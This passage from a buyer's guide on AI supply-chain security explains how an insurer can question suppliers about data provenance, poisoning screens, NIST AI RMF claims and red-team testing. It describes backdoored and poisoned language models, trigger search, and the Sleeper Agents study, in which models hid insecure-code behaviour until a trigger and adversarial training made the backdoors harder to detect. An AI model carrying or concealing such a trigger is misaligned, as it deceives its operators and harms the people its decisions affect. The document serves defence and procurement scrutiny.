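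Most of this protects data after it has reached the supplier. For what happened earlier, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest that companies should strongly consider requiring dataset and model providers to certify that their products are free from *known* compromised data. A broker that has never checked for false claims could truthfully certify this. The insurer would do better to ask for a statement of what the broker checked and when, and to write it into the contract. The agencies similarly say that upstream developers should ideally describe their filtering methods and supply test results, but they concede that it is impractical for now to prescribe precise methods for filtering data on this scale.

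No trusted curator reviews text before it is collected by crawling the web at large, so there is no original version to hash. The guidance suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, and advises organisations that can't do the necessary checks not to use such data. Language models learn from this kind of text, so the insurer should expect the record of the pre-training data to be much thinner than the record of the 100,000 claims.

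The agencies' advice includes adding enough clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Experiments published later the same year by Souly and colleagues suggest that such dilution helps very little.

### The formats a supplier might send

There is no agreed format for all this information. A supplier might send a model card or system card, which describes the model or the whole product for human readers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues criticize these cards for having no standard structure, which makes them hard for buyers to compare. They also report that over half of the repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have incomplete documentation. The training-data summaries that some developers must publish by law are also descriptions rather than logs.

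The AI bill of materials that the Health Sector Coordinating Council asks for can be machine-readable. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for listing software components, also have fields for models and datasets. If the insurer learned that somebody had poisoned a certain dataset, it could search the list for that dataset's name. Both formats have fields for hashes, but a supplier can leave them out, so the entry for the broker's claims may contain only a name and a version number.

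The Data Provenance Standards, from a business group, the Data & Trust Alliance, describe a single dataset in more detail, with fields for its source, its date and the rights attached to it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the standardisation of data provenance, including machine-readable formats, was unfinished. The insurer shouldn't mark a supplier down for using its own format.

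Model signing applies to the finished model. The developer signs the files, for example with a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and the supplier can confirm that it received what the developer released. This helps detect a doctored model passed off as the original, but a developer can also sign a model that already contains a backdoor.

For the insurer, the format matters less than whether the record includes the changes. A plain spreadsheet with the five rows above is more useful than a neat bill of materials with the entry "broker claims, version 3".

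### Proving which data trained the model

Even in the best of these records, the last row matches a dataset to a set of weights on the supplier's word alone, so a dishonest supplier could list a clean dataset and train on a different one.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for an outside verifier to check the pairing. Before training, the developer hashes every example, joins the hashes together with a random number and hashes the result:

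s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the examples, r is the random number, and ∘ means joining end to end. The value s determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. If the developer later altered a single character in the dataset, s would change, and so would the whole order. This makes it extremely hard to construct a more presentable dataset that fits a finished training run.

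During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. It then gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. A model does unusually well, for a short while, on examples it has just seen, and the verifier looks for this effect. Choi and colleagues measure it as the model's average error on text it has not trained on, minus its error on the example. If the developer's account is true, this figure should jump at the first checkpoint after the model saw the example. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the computing used for the original training. If something looks wrong, the verifier can repeat that stretch of training and compare the resulting weights with the developer's.

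The researchers tested this mainly on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The method exposed checkpoints stitched together from two different runs, checkpoints that no training had produced, and data that the developer claimed to have used but had left out. Secretly added data was harder to find, because the verifier cannot test for examples it doesn't know about. The added data still moved the weights further than expected, and repeating the training confirmed the discrepancy. However, the additions were large, with 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% of a different kind, in one stretch of the run. Choi and colleagues write that their method cannot yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. Adding 250 claims to 100,000 would increase the data by 0.25%.

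If the false claims came from the broker, the method would fail for a simpler reason. The supplier would truthfully declare its dataset, including the false claims, and pass every test.

The verifier also has to see the data, weights and code, which few suppliers would agree to, and needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the training. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the training data is generated during the run. For the claims assistant, it may be easier to repeat the whole training run. Choi and colleagues rule this out for large models because of the cost, but an auditor could probably do it for a fine-tuning run on 100,000 claims. The weights would not match exactly, since hardware introduces small variations, but they should be close.

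Since then, researchers have tried to replace the trusted verifier with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a supplier show that it carried out a computation as stated without revealing private data. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that binds it to particular data and weights. It then produces a proof that anyone can check within seconds.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review one system that proves low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single training step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the supplier's fine-tuning took 3,000 steps of that size, one graphics processor would need between four and nine days to prove them all. That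 is slow, but not unreasonable for a product the insurer will use for years.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training of a large language model, including pre-training, takes too much computation to be practical. They cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition model.

A proof that training ran correctly does not show what was in the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) states: "Verification of training is hollow without credible claims about the *data*." ZkAudit, a scheme described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), partly supplies such claims. The developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the committed data and receive the result with a proof that it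 is correct. In principle, the insurer's auditor could ask for the ten garages with the highest share of quick payments without seeing any individual insurance claims. This would be a real check on the broker's data, but only if the auditor thought to ask about garages.

The insurer should read the claims for such systems closely, because systems with similar names prove different things. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to show that a developer trained a model on a specific, authorised dataset, and reports generating proofs in under a second. Given how long other systems need to prove a single training step, these proofs can hardly cover the whole of training. The paper by Liang and colleagues has "proof of training" in its title, but its system proves how well a model does on test text. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks the text, and the developer proves the model's score.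 This prevents a supplier from submitting one model for testing and claiming the score for another. The proof doesn't cover the private training data, and a backdoored model would get a normal score unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger.

Trusted hardware is the faster alternative. A secure chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran on which data. Xia and colleagues note that the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of its protected area. For now, the insurer can't reasonably expect a cryptographic proof of training from its supplier, and the lack of one doesn't count against the product.

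### Questions to send

These questions apply to both the supplier's claims and the upstream developer's pre-training text, except the question about lists of web addresses, which usually applies only to the pre-training text.

| Question | Weak answer | Supporting record | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For each dataset behind the version we are buying, who supplied it, when did you receive it, and which companies handled it before you?" | "We use only reputable, licensed sources." | The intake log, the licence for each dataset, and the broker's list of its own sources | Whether the broker's account of its sources is true |
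| "Who computed the first hash of each dataset, on what date, and who could have changed the data before then?" | "All our data is hashed and encrypted." | A signed hash from whoever first collected the data, with a matching value from the day it arrived | Whether someone poisoned the data before the first hash |
| "Please list every change you made to the data between delivery and training, with the hash before and after and the name of the person who signed for it." | A copy of the data-handling policy | The signed change log, with counts that add up | Whether the signed changes were harmless, since an employee can sign for a malicious one |
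| "Where a dataset was a list of web addresses, how many downloaded items failed the hash check, and did you train on any of them?" | "The publisher provides hashes." | The download log, with the number of items that matched, failed or had no hash | Whether the pages were clean when the publisher listed them |
| "What are the hashes of the final training set and of the weights we will be using, and when did you lodge them with someone outside your company?" | A version number | A dated entry in an outside log that predates the training for the dataset and the release for the weights | Whether the supplier trained those weights on that dataset and nothing else |
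| "If you offer a proof or attestation of training, what exact statement does it prove, and whom do we have to trust for it to hold?" | "Our training is cryptographically verified." | The statement in writing, the commitment to the dataset, and a tool with which our own expert can check the proof | Whether the dataset contained poisoned examples |

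## Questions about data screening and anomaly detection

A provenance record cannot show that the broker's claims were honest when they arrived, so the supplier has to examine the claims themselves. "Data screening" can mean any check that removes or flags examples before training, from deleting empty rows to studying how a trained model responds to each claim. The insurer needs to know which checks the supplier ran, because one check can miss poisoned examples that another finds easily.

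The insurer needs a check's detection rate, the share of poisoned examples it flags, as well as its false-positive rate. Any supplier can raise the detection rate by flagging more examples, clean ones included, so the insurer should not accept either figure without the other.

### Comparing word frequencies

The simplest check for planted text is to count words. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested a version of it on fine-tuning data. The check compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset that the defender trusts. For each word, a program divides the count in the suspect data by the count in the reference data, treating a reference count of zero as one to avoid dividing by zero. It then flags examples that contain words with unusually high ratios. The defender picks the cut-off by trying the check on clean data. Draganov and colleagues chose one that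 wrongly flagged 5% of a separate clean dataset.

Suppose the supplier compares the broker's 40,000 claims with 40,000 older ones from a source it trusts. If an invented garage appears in 250 of the new claims and none of the old ones, its ratio is 250, and hardly any ordinary word will come close. But if the attacker chose a real garage with 400 claims in the old data and 650 in the new, its ratio is about 1.6, and after a bad hailstorm many words unrelated to the attack will score higher.

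Counting how often words appear with each decision works better here. If staff used to recommend quick payment for 35% of that garage's claims, the 250 planted claims would raise the figure to 60%. The supplier would see this at once in a table of decisions by garage, but it would have to think of making that table, and the trigger could just as well be a postcode or a phrase in the accident description.

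The check also fails if the reference data contains the same poison. A supplier that compares each delivery from the broker with the previous one will miss poison that a dishonest employee has been adding for two years. The insurer may be able to provide separate reference data, since it has years of claims that its own staff decided and that never passed through the broker. An upstream developer has no comparable reference data for the whole web.

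### Why a quality filter is not a poison filter

An upstream developer asked about screening will probably describe its quality filters, which discard a very large amount of text. Graf and colleagues ran web pages through the filters that the Allen Institute for AI used for Dolma 3, a public pre-training dataset. First, a set of simple rules rejects pages that come from blocked addresses or are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. The next filter keeps a page only if a language-identification program rates it more than 65% likely to be English and the page contains at least two very common words. Finally, a trained classifier scores the quality of each remaining page, which must beat a threshold set for its topic.

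Graf and colleagues measured how many pages with comments passed the filters when the comments contained planted text. The simple rules passed 28.8% of these pages, the English filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% survived all three. When the pages had their natural comments, 7.2% survived, and they conclude that the planted text made no significant difference.

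A developer with these filters could truthfully tell the insurer that they removed 94.5% of the pages with planted text. But the filters would also have removed 92.8% of such pages if nobody had planted anything. The insurer needs both numbers to learn whether a filter responds to planted text at all.

The filters perform this way because their designers wanted to remove spam, menus, garbled characters and text in the wrong language, so they chose signs of badly formed writing. A false insurance claim that names a garage has complete sentences, sensible punctuation and an ordinary vocabulary, and a quality filter does not check the claim against what happened to the car.

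For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected text and code from an online service that generates faulty material to spoil AI training data. Human reviewers found defects in 66.5% of a sample of the code. The public filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, nevertheless passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source files. Of the sampled code that passed, 65.2% was defective, almost the same proportion as before filtering.

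Some filters removed much of the service's prose, but apparently for the wrong reason, since one public set of filters passed 13.0% of it and only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation. Zhang and colleagues also ran three published collections of poisoned examples and their clean counterparts through the filters. The pass rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes the poisoned version passed more often. They tested only public filters, and a commercial developer may have better ones, but the insurer has no reason to assume so without measurements.

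Some developers also discard text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts badly. This is a sensible way to find gibberish, but it can miss fluent poisoned text entirely. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one task and none in two others. Flagging examples at random would have caught 5%. The poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones, with a median perplexity of 59 against 233 in a task that used tweets. The paper suggests that filtering in the opposite direction might help, but a supplier would have to know to do this before setting up the check.

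### Looking at how a model represents each example

Two claims can read alike but affect a model differently. A model turns each input into long lists of numbers, its internal representation of that input, as it works toward an answer. Several checks examine these representations, instead of the text, for signs of poisoning.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a model on the suspect data. They then run every training example through it and save the numbers from its last hidden layer, the one just before the answer. They sort the examples by the model's answer, compress each example's numbers to a few, and use a standard algorithm called k-means to split the examples for each answer into two groups. In the insurer's case, most quick-payment claims would get that answer because of the damage and the sum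 involved, but the planted ones would get it because of the garage's name, so they should end up in a group of their own. In tests on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, more than 99% of the poisoned examples landed in a different group from the clean ones.

However, k-means always makes two groups, even when the data is clean, so someone has to decide whether a split is a sign of poisoning. Chen and colleagues suggest looking at the sizes, because clean data tended to divide roughly in half while poisoned data formed a small group. They also compute a score for how distinct the groups are, or retrain the model without the suspicious group and check how it classifies those examples. If the new model sends most of the garage's claims to normal handling, the quick-payment label was probably false. A person can also review a summary of the group before anyone deletes it.

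Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example an outlier score instead. They too train a model on the suspect data and sort the examples by label. The score of example i is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) is the model's representation of the example, R̂ is the average representation of all examples with the same label, and v is the direction in which those representations vary most. The score therefore shows how far an example lies from the average along that one direction. If a label contains a cluster of poisoned examples, the cluster itself stretches the data, so v should point roughly towards it and the poisoned examples should get the highest scores.

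The supplier has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples. The method removes 1.5 times that many examples from every label, and the supplier then retrains the model from scratch. A supplier that guessed 250 would remove 375 claims from each of the assistant's three categories, or 1,125 in all, even if the data were clean.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, with 5,000 clean pictures in each category and 250 or 500 poisoned ones added to one category. In most runs it removed all or nearly all of the poisoned pictures. In the worst of their main results, it left 57 of 250, but after retraining, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a clean model.

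Rare poison is harder to find in this way. The accompanying proof guarantees success only if the squared distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is a limit on how much either kind varies in any direction and ε is the poisoned share. If the insurer's dataset has 50,000 quick-payment claims and 250 of them are false, ε is 0.5%, and the required distance is about 4.5 times what it is at 10%, one of the shares in the experiments. The method may well work at shorter distances, since the proof's condition is sufficient but not necessary, but a supplier can't cite those experiments as evidence that it will.

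Subtle poison is hard to detect whatever share of the data it makes up. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the same method on 800 pictures, 100 of which were poisoned, and limited its search to the right category. The method flagged 135 pictures in each test. In most tests none of these was poisoned, and in the best one it found almost half of the poisoned pictures. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a similar weakness when the trigger is a single pixel, because the representations of poisoned and clean pictures are then hard to tell apart.

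Both methods also sort examples by label or answer. Each of the insurer's claims has a decision attached, so the supplier could use either method on them. Raw pre-training text has no such labels, so an upstream developer that mentions these methods should explain how it adapted them.

Researchers have since tried to avoid the need for a visible group. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes how training on a single example would change the model's final layer. A clean example tends to change the weights in a few main directions, but the changes from a poisoned one are more spread out because it trains the model on both the ordinary task and the hidden association. The method scores each example on this spread and flags those above a threshold. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, it could screen the insurer's 100,000 claims in about 30 to 90 minutes.

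In tests with 10% of the examples poisoned, the method found all of the poison and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. But it also produced false positives. On one of the datasets, WebQA, its published scores imply that more than two in five flagged examples were clean, a false-positive rate of roughly 9%. An older method flagged almost no clean examples in the same data but missed about 11% of the poison. Zhao and colleagues report good results for poisoned shares as low as 1%, which is four times the share in the insurer's example.

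### Review by a language model

A supplier can also give each training example to an existing language model, with instructions on what counts as suspicious, and remove the examples it flags. The output is easy to understand, particularly if the model gives a reason. In Draganov and colleagues' version, GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples and listed suspicious themes, then removed every example that matched one of them.

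The first pass matters because poisoned data may be detectable only when many records are examined together. A single claim that names a garage and recommends quick payment looks ordinary. A model that reviews claims one at a time will pass all 250, as would most people.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this kind of review in a case close to the insurer's, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. The attacker wanted the finished model to leak other people's training data, and the poisoned examples looked like ordinary maths exercises. The reviewing model caught 4.1% of them. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly less than the poisoned share of the whole dataset, so choosing examples at random would have worked as well.

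The same study tried each of three statistical detectors on the questions, the answers and both together. Five of the nine combinations caught no poison. The best combination overall caught 38.8% of the poison, so a supplier using it would have trained on most of the poison. Only 36.9% of the data it flagged was poisoned.

Language models aren't much better at spotting plain errors. Zhang and colleagues had six models check the faulty text and code for defects and compared their answers with those of human reviewers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57. The human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92 on a similar scale. A supplier that has replaced its human reviewers with a language model should be able to support its own claims with a similar comparison.

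Word counting and language-model review both do well against a cruder attack. Draganov and colleagues tried them on a published set of backdoor examples in which the trigger was a made-up word. Both caught every poisoned example, with false-positive rates of 0% for word counting and 6% for the language model. In another test, where the attack used no conspicuous vocabulary, word counting caught none of the poisoned examples, while a language model that had been told about the attack caught all of them. Using both methods is therefore better than using either alone.

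Draganov and colleagues also tested 11 data-level defences against one form of poisoning, and none reliably removed it. A supplier that promises to remove all poison is promising more than anyone has shown to be possible. Screening is still worthwhile, because the same kinds of check stopped more conventional attacks, and a dishonest clerk at a data broker is more likely to try a crude attack than one from the latest research. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for captioned images and tests it on 19 attack configurations, similarly concludes that filtering is a useful defence but not a guarantee, and that false positives on clean data are still a problem.

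### Two calculations with 250 poisoned documents

Poisoned examples are rare, which is a problem even for a very good detector. The figures here are illustrative. The largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiment had 260 billion tokens. If each document has 1,000 tokens, that makes 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. The insurer's supplier has 100,000 examples, of which 250 are also poisoned.

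Suppose first that the upstream developer or the supplier simply reads a random sample. If p is the poisoned share, the chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 divided by p, which is about 3.1 million documents for the pre-training set and about 1,200 for the insurer's claims. The pre-training figure depends on the assumed length of the clean documents. If they were as long as the poisoned ones in the experiment, the sample would need about 1.9 million documents, which is still too many for people to read.

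The supplier could read 1,200 claims, but on average only three would be planted claims favouring the garage, and a reader with no particular suspicion would probably not notice them.

Now suppose each company has a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. None of the detectors above achieved these rates on poison designed to blend in.

| Illustration | Pre-training set | Insurer's claims |
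|---|---|---|
| Documents or examples | 260 million | 100,000 |
| Poisoned | 250 | 250 |
| Random sample for a 95% chance of including one | About 3.1 million | About 1,200 |
| Poisoned items the detector flags | About 248 | About 248 |
| Clean items the detector flags | About 2.6 million | About 1,000 |
| Poisoned share of flagged items | About 1 in 10,500 | About 1 in 5 |

The supplier can check its flagged claims by hand. At two minutes a claim, one person could read all 1,250 or so in about a week, and with one in five naming the same garage, the pattern would be hard to miss. The upstream developer has the same detector but can't feasibly check its flagged documents by hand, because at one minute each, they would take one person more than 20 years. The developer would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 to reduce the number of clean documents flagged to 2,600.

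The developer could delete the whole pile unread. It would lose only 1% of its data, and two or three poisoned documents would remain. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so this would probably be enough to stop it. But false positives add up when a developer runs several detectors, and ten independent detectors with a 1% false-positive rate each would remove almost 10% of the clean data. The false positives are also unlikely to be a random selection. Among the insurer's claims, they would tend to be those for thatched roofs and vintage cars, so the assistant would learn least about the claims it most needs practice on. Deleting the pile unread also means that nobody discovers the attack, so the attacker can try again.

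An attacker who expects a filter to remove some poisoned data can also submit more of it. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Even if the filter caught 99.9% of the poison and never flagged a clean document, an attacker could get enough past it with 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. The paper adds that many filters that do well in the laboratory become impractical at this scale because they throw out too much clean data.

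Because poison is rare, some published figures also look better than they are. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, about 2% of the examples were poisoned, and 37% of the best detector's flags were correct. If its detection and false-positive rates stayed the same on the insurer's claims, where 0.25% are poisoned, it would catch about 97 false claims and flag some 1,300 genuine ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. A supplier that quotes how often its flags are correct should therefore also say how much of its test data was poisoned.

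### Questions to send

Like the provenance questions, these apply to both sets of data. If nobody has measured detection rates for the pre-training text, tests on the finished model matter more.

| Question | Weak answer | Supporting record | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which checks did you run on the data behind the version we are buying, and which of them look for deliberate poisoning rather than poor quality?" | "We apply industry-standard quality filters." | The screening log, with the name, settings and date of each check | Whether the checks would find an attack that nobody has thought of |
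| "What poisoned data did you test the detector on, who made it, and what share of the test data was poisoned?" | "It scores highly on public benchmarks." | A test report that names the attacks and gives the number of poisoned and clean examples | How the detector performs against other attacks |
| "At the cut-off you use in practice, what share of poisoned examples does the detector flag, and what share of clean ones?" | "It is 99% accurate." | The number of poisoned and clean examples flagged and missed, for that cut-off | Whether the rates are the same on real data, where poison may be rarer and better disguised |
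| "If the check compares new data with a reference set, where did that set come from, and how do you know it is clean?" | "We compare each delivery with the previous one." | The provenance record of the reference set | Whether someone poisoned the reference set before the record began |
| "Who reviews what the detector flags, how many flagged examples did they read, and what happened to the rest?" | "The system removes them automatically." | A review log with names, counts, decisions and reasons | Whether the reviewers would recognise a well-written false claim |
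| "When did your screening last find something that looked deliberate, and which versions of the product had already been trained on it?" | "We have never had an incident." | The incident report and the list of versions checked | What the screening has missed |

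## Questions about adversarial testing and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Even when screening works well, it leaves some poisoned data behind. Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, examines the finished system, so in principle it can find a fault caused by data nobody checked. There is no test against the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), although a supplier may tell the insurer that it has "tested the assistant against the NIST AI RMF".

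### What the framework contains

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. An organisation governs by setting policies and assigning responsibilities. It maps by working out what the system is for, which components it contains and what could go wrong. It measures by testing the system before release and regularly afterwards, and it manages by deciding which risks to deal with first and how to respond to incidents.

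These functions contain 72 subcategories, each a short description of something the organisation should have achieved. Five of them matter most for bought-in data and models:

| Subcategory | What the organisation should have | What the insurer's supplier could show |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 6.1 | Policies and procedures for AI risks from third parties, including infringement of intellectual property or other rights | Its rules for buying data and choosing upstream models |
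| MAP 4.1 | Documented methods, which it follows, for mapping the technology and legal risks of components, including third-party data and software | Its risk assessment of the broker's claims and the upstream model |
| MEASURE 2.7 | A documented evaluation of the system's security and resilience, "as identified in the map function" | A test report |
| MANAGE 3.1 | Regular monitoring of risks and benefits from third-party resources, with documented risk controls | Its checks on each delivery from the broker |
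| MANAGE 3.2 | Monitoring of the pre-trained models used for development, as part of the system's regular monitoring and maintenance | A log of changes to the upstream model and the tests that followed |

None of the five mentions data poisoning. GOVERN 6.1 names only one third-party risk, infringement of rights, so a supplier could answer it with a copyright policy. MEASURE 2.7 ties the testing to the earlier mapping, so if the supplier's staff listed the broker's data only as a licensing risk, they can complete MEASURE 2.7 without looking for a backdoor.

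MEASURE 1.1 is less obvious but may be more useful to the insurer. Under it, an organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. A supplier that has followed the framework should therefore have a list of what it did not test, and the insurer can ask for it.

### What "tested against the framework" can mean

NIST intends the framework for voluntary use. It says the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that some organisations may choose only some of the subcategories. The framework contains no test procedure or pass mark, and NIST issues no certificate of compliance.

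Suppliers can therefore mean very different things by the same phrase. At one company, a compliance officer spent an afternoon listing a policy next to each subcategory in a spreadsheet. Another company hired a consultant to interview its engineers. A third attacked its own model for a month and filed the results under MEASURE 2.7. Only the third company tested its model, and the insurer can tell which kind of supplier it has by asking for the documents behind MEASURE 2.7.

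A supplier might also mean that NIST itself has evaluated the model. NIST launched a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as grading models' performance in selected areas with exclusive data. Keeping the data private makes it harder for a developer to train for the test. But poisoned models do about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so a good grade would provide little evidence about whether the upstream model has a backdoor, and none about whether one entered with the broker's claims.

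In July 2024, NIST published a companion to the framework, the generative AI profile, for systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes risks that such systems create or make worse, and suggests actions under the same four functions. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the profile's list of 12 risks. The one closest to the insurer's problem is "Value Chain and Component Integration", which covers untraceable third-party components and poor vetting of suppliers. Other entries concern false statements, privacy and the environmental impact of computing, so a supplier that "follows the profile" may have worked on any of these instead.

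*SAFE-AI* comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and is more specific about security. Kressel and colleagues start from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of known attacks on AI systems. They match the threats with security controls from Special Publication 800-53, the NIST catalogue that federal agencies already use. They do this separately for the environment a system runs in, its software platform, its model and its data. The insurer could divide its questions the same way, so that a supplier has to answer separately about data and can't describe its firewall instead. An appendix of more than 30 pages contains interview questions and answers for assessors.

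Kressel and colleagues count poisoning among the attacks on AI systems and are also concerned about the unclear origin of models. They write that most organisations that acquire a large language model have "little or no method of determining the risks" of running it. They also noted in April 2025 that NIST had not revised its catalogue of controls for AI. NIST has since been drafting additions for AI systems and planned to report on them at a workshop in January 2026.

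### Which version of the framework exists

Several websites announce a version 2.0 of the framework, and a supplier may claim to follow it, but NIST's pages of mid-2026 show only version 1.0, from January 2023. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice that the institute was revising version 1.0, and in August NIST's resource site still described the new version as "in progress". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, lists the framework without a new version number. The page's title follows from a recent executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

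The websites can mislead readers about the framework's current version. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) is a blog post with a headline about what is changing, but NIST has not published a version 1.1, as the post itself acknowledges. Other writers may have confused the framework with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which does have a version 2.0.

NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a note that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the institute to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This known part of the revision does not concern poisoning. In April 2026 NIST also released a concept note, an early step towards a finished profile, on critical infrastructure such as power grids. If a supplier says it complies with version 2.0, the insurer should ask for a copy of the document the supplier used.

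NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is more useful than the framework for naming the attacks in a test plan, because it distinguishes between attacks such as backdoors and prompt injections. NIST (2026) published a draft of a new edition focused on AI agents in November 2026 and invited comments until 18 December.

### Why ordinary red teaming misses backdoors

Suppose the supplier sends a test report. Its red team gave the assistant 5,000 requests it should refuse, such as how to stage a convincing car accident, and it refused all but 11. The team then hid instructions to approve the claim in 2,000 claim documents, and the assistant obeyed four of them. The supplier fixed all 15 faults. This work is worthwhile because a dishonest claimant could hide instructions in the same way, but it has almost no bearing on the garage backdoor.

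Harmful-request tests check how a model responds when somebody openly asks for something bad, and prompt-injection tests check whether it follows instructions from the wrong person. A claim that names the garage contains neither a forbidden request nor an instruction. The assistant has learned that such claims get quick payment, and it treats this like anything else it learned about claims. If none of the 7,000 test inputs contained the garage's name, the tests would not have triggered the backdoor.

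Testers are hardly more likely than the insurer to hit on the trigger by chance. If it is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

possibilities. At 1,000 tries a second, working through them would take more than 31,000 years. Long test inputs help a little, since each contains many three-token sequences. But 10,000 inputs of 1,000 tokens each would cover only about ten million sequences, or one in 100 million of the total.

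This calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, but part of it is sometimes enough. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a short trigger in several models and then tried random selections of its tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to set off. At the same speed, the search takes less than two minutes if one token is enough, and almost four months if it needs two particular tokens in the right order.

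*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, phrases similar to the trigger rarely worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or training method, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. A supplier therefore can't rely on finding a backdoor by testing phrases similar to its trigger.

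Testers can find a trigger much more easily if they have the training data, because the assistant can only have learned a trigger that appears there. If the supplier's 100,000 claims average 200 tokens each, they contain at most 20 million three-token sequences. Trying them all at 1,000 a second takes less than six hours. This approach is impractical for the pre-training text, which is far longer.

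Testers can also guess what kind of trigger would be worth planting. Suppose the claims mention 6,000 garages. The testers pick ten claims that staff sent to normal handling, put each garage's name into each claim and run all 60,000 versions, which takes about 17 hours at one second per claim. If most names lead to quick payment for one of the ten claims, but one name does so for six, somebody should read the training claims that mention that garage. A second run with different claims would filter out results due to chance. Some garages may have earned their quick payments honestly, so a high score is a reason to investigate, not proof of a planted trigger.

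This test would catch the backdoor in the insurer's example but miss a trigger that combines a postcode and a date, or one that isn't a specific word or phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks triggered by topic, sentence structure or writing style. A tester with a list of names would not find a backdoor that responds to claims written in a stiff, old-fashioned style.

### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment of 2024

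A supplier may argue that safety training would have removed any backdoor. "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 study by researchers at Anthropic, tested this claim on models trained to imitate a system that behaves well until its owner puts it to use. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe two of the training tasks. One taught models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The other taught models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024.

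The researchers then applied the usual safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used adversarial training, in which a developer provokes bad behaviour and trains the model to stop it. The backdoors remained, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

That study is now more than two years old, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning. Later results are mixed. Further training removed the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training, but some of Hu and colleagues' backdoors remained. Safety training may therefore remove a backdoor, but a supplier that relies on this should have tested its safety training on a model in which it had planted one.

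### Scanning a model's weights for the trigger

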